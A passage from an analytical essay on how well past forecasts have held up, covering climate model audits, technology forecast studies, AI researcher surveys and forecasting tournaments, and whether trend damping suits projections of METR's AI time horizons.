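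The audited 2007 report scored 0.56, but Hausfather and colleagues left it out of their main results because ten years was too short a test. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (December 2025), Hausfather found that the models behind the report match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, but modellers ran them in about 2004, so only the later part of that match is a successful forecast. For trends that start in the early 2000s, the models show less warming than was observed. Some of the recent extra warming may be natural variation, but a forecast of no change was less accurate either way. In its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization puts the average temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above pre-industrial levels and expects 2015 to 2026 to be the 12 warmest years on record.

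The modellers probably succeeded because they had a mechanism that scientists had tested separately from any forecast. Greenhouse gases trap heat, and their concentration was rising. In the early 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have predicted the wrong direction, while even crude models with the right physics predicted warming. By the broad definition of "conservative" that Armstrong and colleagues adopted in 2015, the warming forecast seems to be the conservative one. Yet in the same paper they cited the 2007 audit as proof that the IPCC's methods were invalid.

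The auditors' warning about complexity seems better supported. The newest generation of climate models shows warming about 23% faster than observed since 1970, because some of them are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. Knowing the mechanism also didn't justify every dramatic forecast. Schmidt describes how the climate scientist William Connolley bet that Arctic sea ice would keep shrinking at a steady rate and won against people who expected it to collapse.

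AI forecasters can't make this defence as confidently. Their closest equivalent to physics is scaling laws, measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text. These relationships have been fairly regular, but nobody has a tested account of how well a model must predict text before it can do a researcher's job.

### Technology forecasts in retrospect

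The climate audit is a single case, but researchers have also reviewed large sets of old technology forecasts to see which kinds were accurate.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early.

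A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 2026 forecast that a technology will arrive in 2036 would succeed if the technology arrived between 2033 and 2039. About 38% of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those reaching 11 years or more did, even though the test gives longer forecasts a wider window.

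Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true, and overall accuracy was "quite high".

Kott and Perconti's test was easier in several ways. A technology counted if it existed by 2020 anywhere in the world, even as a qualified prototype, and the assessors could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to judge, and changed "X may be possible if research goes well" to "X will be available". They also couldn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to imagine. Mostly, though, they asked whether a technology would exist by a distant date. Fye and colleagues asked the harder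 question of whether it would arrive close to a particular year, which people forecasting AGI timelines also have to answer.

Some older evidence concerns overconfidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. But Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, although faster chips and better networks were mostly continuations of existing trends, and AGI may not be.

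Official projections of solar power were wrong in the opposite direction. For years, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual outlook showed yearly solar installations levelling off or growing slowly, but actual installations repeatedly exceeded it. The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and more than 400 in 2023. The agency calls these scenarios, not forecasts, because they assume particular government policies, but that doesn't fully explain why they were too low for so long.

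Cost forecasts followed the same pattern. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 model projections of how fast solar power's cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by about 15% a year. The price of solar panels had been falling by roughly 10% a year for decades, so extending that trend would have been closer than any of the models. But solar is famous because the miss was so large, and other energy forecasts have been too optimistic. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that energy might be free within a few decades.

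None of these studies shows which method is best at 20 years or more. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts that long because there were so few. In the examples here, the methods that did well over long periods projected a measured quantity, such as temperature or cost, using a tested mechanism or a long and steady trend. Forecasts of the year an event would happen did much worse. Many AGI timelines combine the two by projecting computation or task length and then judging what level amounts to AGI. The historical evidence supports the projection more than that judgment.

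### Audits of AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND but didn't rate individual forecasts principle by principle. They found that the field lacks resolved forecasts and that its influential models lack independent validation. They want these models to get the kind of scrutiny that climate models get, from institutions independent of the organisations whose futures are being forecast.

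Their own report isn't wholly independent in that sense. They disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. The finding about validation doesn't depend on who drafted it, but the report's details need checking because it describes the 2023 researcher survey inconsistently.

In a more ambitious audit, the self-published book *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applies methods from finance to the forecasts by Aschenbrenner, Cotra, Davidson and METR and to the researcher surveys. Kacper Saks is an engineer who builds automated trading systems. If a trader tries 200 strategies on past data and keeps the best one, its past profits will exaggerate its future profits, because some of the past profits were luck. Finance corrects for this by discounting the strategy's results according to how many others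 the trader tried. Saks argues that AI forecasters also choose among many ways of fitting the past, and that their stated ranges are too narrow because they don't account for that choice. The book's method widens each range to compensate.

The analogy has problems, some of which Saks admits. The correction requires knowing how many alternatives a forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely disclose. It also assumes a stable series of independent results, but AI progress is neither stable nor independent from year to year.

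Before doing the calculation, Saks publicly predicted that the correction would make the range of one landmark forecast at least 2.3 times as wide. The actual factor was 1.285, which would turn a ten-year range into one of about 13 years. Saks openly reports the miss and concludes that the method worked and the prediction was overconfident. But even a factor of 2.3 wouldn't have validated the method. That would require checking whether the wider ranges contain the true outcome about as often as they should. They may still be much too narrow, because the correction accounts for luck in choosing a model but not for a wrong idea of what AGI requires.

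Saks's simpler proposal is more useful. Saks suggests scoring each forecast, as it stood on its publication date, against what has happened since. This requires no assumptions borrowed from finance, and several of the forecasts are now old enough to score.

### What an audit can establish

The most useful thing an auditor can identify in an AI forecast is probably which assumptions affect the answer most, as METR did with the AI Futures Model. A count of violated principles wouldn't have shown how much the model's date depends on a single parameter. But we can't tell from METR's finding whether that date is too early or too late.

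A bad score for one forecast isn't evidence for a competing forecast. Green and Armstrong rated the IPCC's procedures but not the no-change forecast they recommended instead. Armstrong later wrote that this forecast followed the principles with some minor exceptions, but it gives no weight to greenhouse gases, and one of the principles is to use all important variables. Similarly, serious faults in AI 2027 would be a reason to trust its dates less, but expecting AGI in 2060 would require separate evidence.

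## How have AI forecasts turned out so far?

Many early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and test scores and mathematical results have come years before they expected. Their forecasts of AI's practical effects have been more accurate, though they have sometimes overestimated those effects.

### Early predictions

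In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass for human in conversation about 30% of the time, which was too early. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions since then of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. Stuart Armstrong, who had no part in the Golden Rule checklist, reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

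Experts' predicted dates often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction, made by 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had also clustered around that range. There was little support for the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

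Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. This suggests that everyone was guessing in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the later guesses were wrong. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 20 years away could still be right. Still, Armstrong and Sotala persuasively attribute the poor performance to a lack of feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that chance.

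### The researcher surveys

Smaller questions do provide feedback. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or beating the best players of Angry Birds. Alexander later graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date, and six had come later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range the researchers gave.

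Grace asked the same questions again in summer 2022, mostly of different researchers, whose forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones had happened by the following year, all before their median forecast dates. Three had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that was 2027. ChatGPT reached another five within three months of the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

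The score of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so anyone grading it in 2023 could find only early arrivals. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the same problem in Metaculus data. There, 35 events whose deadlines hadn't yet passed, 1.7% of the sample, visibly changed how well calibrated the site's forecasters seemed.

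The researchers' forecasts were still too late after allowing for this. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. With well-calibrated forecasts, we would expect only about three such surprises among all 32 milestones. But ChatGPT accounts for at least half of the eight, so they are closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

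Alexander suspects that respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved back by three years. A researcher who always answers "six years" for a medium-hard problem will look very accurate if AI solves it six years later, but badly wrong if asked again just before it does. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions cluster at 16 to 25 years away, which looks like the same habit on a harder question.

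More practiced forecasters also found AI difficult. On 1,373 yes-or-no questions, Metaculus forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened. Their advantage was 1.25 points overall but only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI, which may just have been harder.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a more careful exercise, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part over four months in 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them in four stages, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

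According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. In the table, MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Question | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
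| Chance given to AI's eventual MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| Chance given to AI's eventual MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| Chance given to AI's eventual QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
| Chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
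| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were therefore less wrong about AI, which advanced quickly, but more wrong about climate technology, which didn't. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that experts are better forecasters.

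Typical participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or an extension of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate on the AI benchmarks. The typical member of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

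### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the next year. It recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and the 421 respondents were far from typical. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

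The table compares their median forecasts with what happened. The last column gives the relative absolute error (RAE). An RAE above 1 means the forecast was less accurate than predicting no change.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
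| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 5.6 |

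The benchmark forecasts are impressive for a crowd of mostly junior volunteers, but the starting points used to score them make them look a little better than they were. Some people answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Measured from the o3 score, the SWE-bench forecast has an RAE of 0.77, only slightly better than a forecast of no change.

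The respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Similar reasoning may have affected their forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high", and it did. They did better on cybersecurity and autonomy, giving 60% and 65% chances respectively that those ratings would increase, and both did.

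The revenue miss is harder to explain away, because an outdated starting figure accounts for only part of it. The organisers used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies were making about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the result. These respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected it to progress faster than almost anyone else did.

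Ajeya Cotra, the author of Bio Anchors, came third in the survey with a similar pattern of errors. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and forecasting only $17 billion in revenue. Cotra's median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has a much broader membership. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of the leading AI companies. For most quantities, each panellist gives a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, with written reasons.

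In its early forecasts, the panel expected AI progress to come later than it did, often by years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared 18 months of these forecasts with the results. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

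Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had, collectively, already solved three.

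In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. Both forecasts imply a little more than one doubling in eight months, almost exactly METR's long-run rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Extending the long-run trend was sensible, but progress in 2026 was faster than that trend.

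Todd mostly forecast faster progress than the panel did, but some of the forecasts were still too slow. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. Todd also predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right in October. Todd's main explanation is that forecasters in 2025 couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, and many assumed it would at least partly fade.

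Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, which many readers considered extreme, underestimated the largest company's revenue in September 2026. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, however, may prove too high.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders came closest. Todd has a stake in this result, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But Todd gives the individual figures, and the institute that runs the panel also found that its forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores.

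The ranking of experts above superforecasters is less certain. The panel's two groups mostly agreed, and the superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than the experts have. The institute asks panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By then, the superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

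### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest error on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

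In Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066. In the 2022 survey it was 2037, which was 29 years earlier but still about a decade too late. The dates for most other milestones moved later.

LEAP's forecasters did somewhat better. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so the Navier–Stokes result alone can't show that these probabilities were unreasonable, but the forecasts fit the same pattern as those for FrontierMath.

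The panellists' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Many who gave low forecasts started from the rate at which mathematicians had solved the seven problems, which was one in 25 years. Starting from a past rate is a standard forecasting technique, but this rate was for human mathematicians. Others noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so some of the low probabilities may have reflected the rules rather than expectations about AI. Several thought that the problems needed deep new concepts and that current AI could only recombine known methods. Todd had also expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

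### Where forecasters expected too much

A laboratory trial had the opposite result. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete the kinds of biology tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the AI models available that summer, some with their safety restrictions removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

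The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. The superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The superforecasters' caution helped them here, though it had hurt them when they forecast benchmark results. The differences between the groups are uncertain because only 17 virologists took part. Newer models may also help novices more.

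This result is compatible with OpenAI's decision to raise its biological risk rating, which the AI Digest respondents had thought unlikely. OpenAI was judging what its models could help people do, while Active Site counted how many people actually did it. Forecasters who expected strong models to quickly make novices competent in a laboratory underestimated how hard it is to turn that help into successful lab work.

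Forecasters also expected the public to care about AI sooner than it did. The AI Digest respondents' forecast of 2% was about three times the actual figure, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm people within the year. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in output or employment by now.

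Some forecasts of AI's practical effects were too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue also grew much faster than expected. The claim that people underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effects is therefore too simple, though it does fit the forecasts about AI making novices competent at virology and about widespread public alarm.

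### Should forecasters have listened to company leaders?

Leaders of AI companies did best by Todd's scoring, though they were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

AI forecasts look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

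Much of the disagreement between the ledger and Todd's rule comes from how they treat events that happen later than predicted. The ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd's rule allows up to three times as long. The ledger also consists of the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and almost any forecaster who always predicts events too early will look good with the right multiplier. A fairer test would apply the same rule to company leaders' current predictions.

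The boldest claims by leaders of the top AI companies can't be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The earliest of those years, 2026, is almost over.

The forecasting literature gives good reasons to distrust forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome. The Golden Rule checklist's guidelines on hidden purposes and ethics statements aim to limit the bias such a stake can cause. Company leaders benefit from optimism because it attracts investors, customers and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that marketing partly explains some of the boldest predictions.

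Outsiders can share this optimism. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A correction for this bias, fitted to older markets, reduced the error on newer ones by only 1.5%.

Company leaders may have come closest because they see new models before anyone else and know how much their companies plan to spend. They may also have been lucky, since people who always predict fast progress will be more accurate than everyone else when progress is fast. The record since 2022 isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because it includes no period of disappointing AI progress.

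The Navier–Stokes problem shows how forecasters can go wrong by dismissing a source that has a stake in the outcome. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". According to LEAP, panellists with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed such corporate statements. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and does not sell AI. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. The solution came about 20 months after Hassabis spoke, from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

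Hassabis gave a date for work in progress that outsiders knew very little about. Musk's prediction that AI would outsmart any human was much vaguer, and he had less private evidence for it. Two examples can't establish a rule, but it is reasonable to ask what a forecaster with a stake in the outcome knows that others don't, and to expect delays. Ignoring company leaders altogether would have made most forecasts of the past two years worse.

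### How much the record can show

All the recent results come from one short period in which one family of methods kept improving. The same few models raised the scores on FrontierMath, Cybench and SWE-bench and brought in the revenue, so a forecaster who correctly expected those models to improve would be right on most questions. Hundreds of people answered dozens of questions, but their answers provide far fewer independent tests. If scaling had stalled in 2024, the superforecasters would probably have come first and the company leaders last.

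Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look slower than they were. If AI passes a score that they expected in 2030, anyone can record the error immediately, but if AI is going to miss that score, nobody will know for certain until 2030. Todd's list and others like it will therefore contain a larger share of forecasts that were too slow than a complete scoring would. The FrontierMath forecasts were too slow regardless, since AI has already passed the forecast level and a best score can't fall. The AI Digest survey is better evidence in this respect because all its questions were about the end of 2025 and the organisers scored them after that.

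The questions were also much easier to forecast than the timing of AGI. Most covered a year or two and had a clear numerical answer. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about existential risk by 2100. The more accurate forecasters had no shared view of the long-term future for others to adopt.

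The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered.

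## Should forecasters assume that fast AI progress will slow?

Many forecasters assumed in 2025 that the recent speed-up in AI would at least partly fade, and their forecasts were too low. Good research supported their assumption. Armstrong and colleagues found eight papers that tested shrinking a trend, which means forecasting a weaker trend than the recent one, and it reduced error in seven. For AI, it would have increased error since early 2025. But some causes of AI progress, especially spending, can't keep growing at their present rate for long, so the case for expecting a slowdown is much stronger for forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

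### How damping works

A damped trend adds less growth in each period than in the one before. The standard formula for a forecast h periods ahead is:

forecast = L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

Here L is the current level, b is the recent growth per period, and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. The trend continues unchanged if φ is 1, and the formula gives the no-change forecast if φ is 0. AI time horizons grow by multiplying, so a forecaster would apply the formula to the number of doublings.

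If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 0.75 doublings per quarter. Without damping, that adds up to six doublings in two years, which makes the horizon 64 times as long. With a damping factor φ of 0.9 per quarter, the first quarter adds 0.68 doublings, the second adds 0.61 and the eighth adds 0.32. The total is about 3.8 doublings, which makes the horizon about 14 times as long.

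The result depends heavily on φ. With φ at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the horizon grows 28-fold. Damping also caps the forecast. With φ at 0.9, the total can't exceed 6.75 doublings, or about 108 times the current level, however far ahead the forecast reaches.

Forecasters usually choose φ by seeing which value worked best on the series so far, or on many similar ones. AI forecasters have one short series that hasn't clearly slowed yet, so this method would probably lead them to use no damping. Anyone who sets φ to 0.9 is relying on experience with other subjects.

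### When to damp, and the Moore's law exception

Armstrong and colleagues recommend modifying a trend in four situations: when the series is variable or unstable, when the trend conflicts with known causes, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, and when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

However, damping isn't conservative, in their sense, if it departs from a consistent long-term trend with well-supported, persistent causes. Their example is Moore's law, that computer performance doubles roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, and they saw reason to expect its causes to persist. Damping also isn't conservative when a change in the causes should strengthen the trend, as when a company introduces a much better product.

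It is hard to tell whether the causes of a trend will persist, even for Moore's law. In July 2015, a few months after Armstrong and colleagues finished their paper, Intel's chief executive said that each new generation of the company's chips was taking about two and a half years instead of two.

Whether the exception applies to AI depends on which causes a forecaster considers. More computation and better algorithms have improved AI for over a decade, which is a reason not to damp the trend. If AI is now speeding up AI research, forecasters have reason to expect faster growth. But the growth in computation comes largely from growth in spending, which has limits that forecasters can calculate.

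### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon compares AI models with skilled professionals on the same tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the professionals' successful attempts took, and METR runs each AI model six times. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours. Someone familiar with the project may need much less time.

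The measured growth rate depends on where the series starts. The doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column projects each one forward two years.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 300 times |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend using the longest valid series, because forecasters can change the answer a lot by choosing where the data starts. In one study they cite, a model predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from 30. By this guideline, AI forecasters should use the long-run doubling time of 196 days. But the long-run trend is long mainly because it includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the only models in the series from before 2023, and METR didn't run those three on its newer tasks.

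The recent trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

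Some of the speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through much of this easier range in 2024. But the easier range can't explain the later rise from about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling roughly every four months.

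The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks whose times METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or more than halve the horizons. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would bias the growth rate, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

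By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The time horizon of the best current models is therefore uncertain. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

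The growth rate is unstable enough that the first condition for damping arguably applies. The condition that a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back applies to forecasts beyond about 2034 if the forecaster uses the whole series, or beyond late 2029 if they use only the data since 2024. The last condition doesn't strictly apply, because the short-term and long-term trends both point upward, although Armstrong and colleagues also mention moving a short-term trend toward a long-term one.

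### Would damping have helped?

We can check this against the past two years. Suppose a forecaster started in February 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour. Results from about six models already suggested that the doubling time had shortened to around four months. The table compares three forecasts with METR's later estimates.

| Forecast | November 2025 | February 2026 |
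|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (seven-month doubling) | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Recent trend, damped by 0.9 per quarter | 3.6 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Recent trend, undamped | 4.8 hours | 7.3 hours |
| METR's estimate (95% interval) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The undamped recent trend came closest both times. By February, the other two forecasts were below METR's interval. The two comparisons are little more than a single test, because both dates are from the same run of fast progress. February's estimate is also very uncertain.

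Cotra's January 2026 forecast has a similar history. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had closed much of the gap between five and 24 hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days from November 2025, it would reach about 120 hours by then, so Cotra has in effect accepted the fastest trend.

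Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, often placing forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and Todd had also given too little weight to the chance that it would speed up further.

A second mistake made the first one worse. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it. Todd came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Someone who expects the same number of percentage points each year will forecast too little for a test that AI has only just begun to solve. (The rule has to fail near the top, since a score of 60% can't double.)

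Forecasting a midpoint between the old trend and the new one was reasonable given what forecasters knew, but it expressed their uncertainty poorly. If either trend holds, the result won't be the midpoint. A forecast that gave each trend a substantial chance would have been more useful to anyone planning for the faster one.

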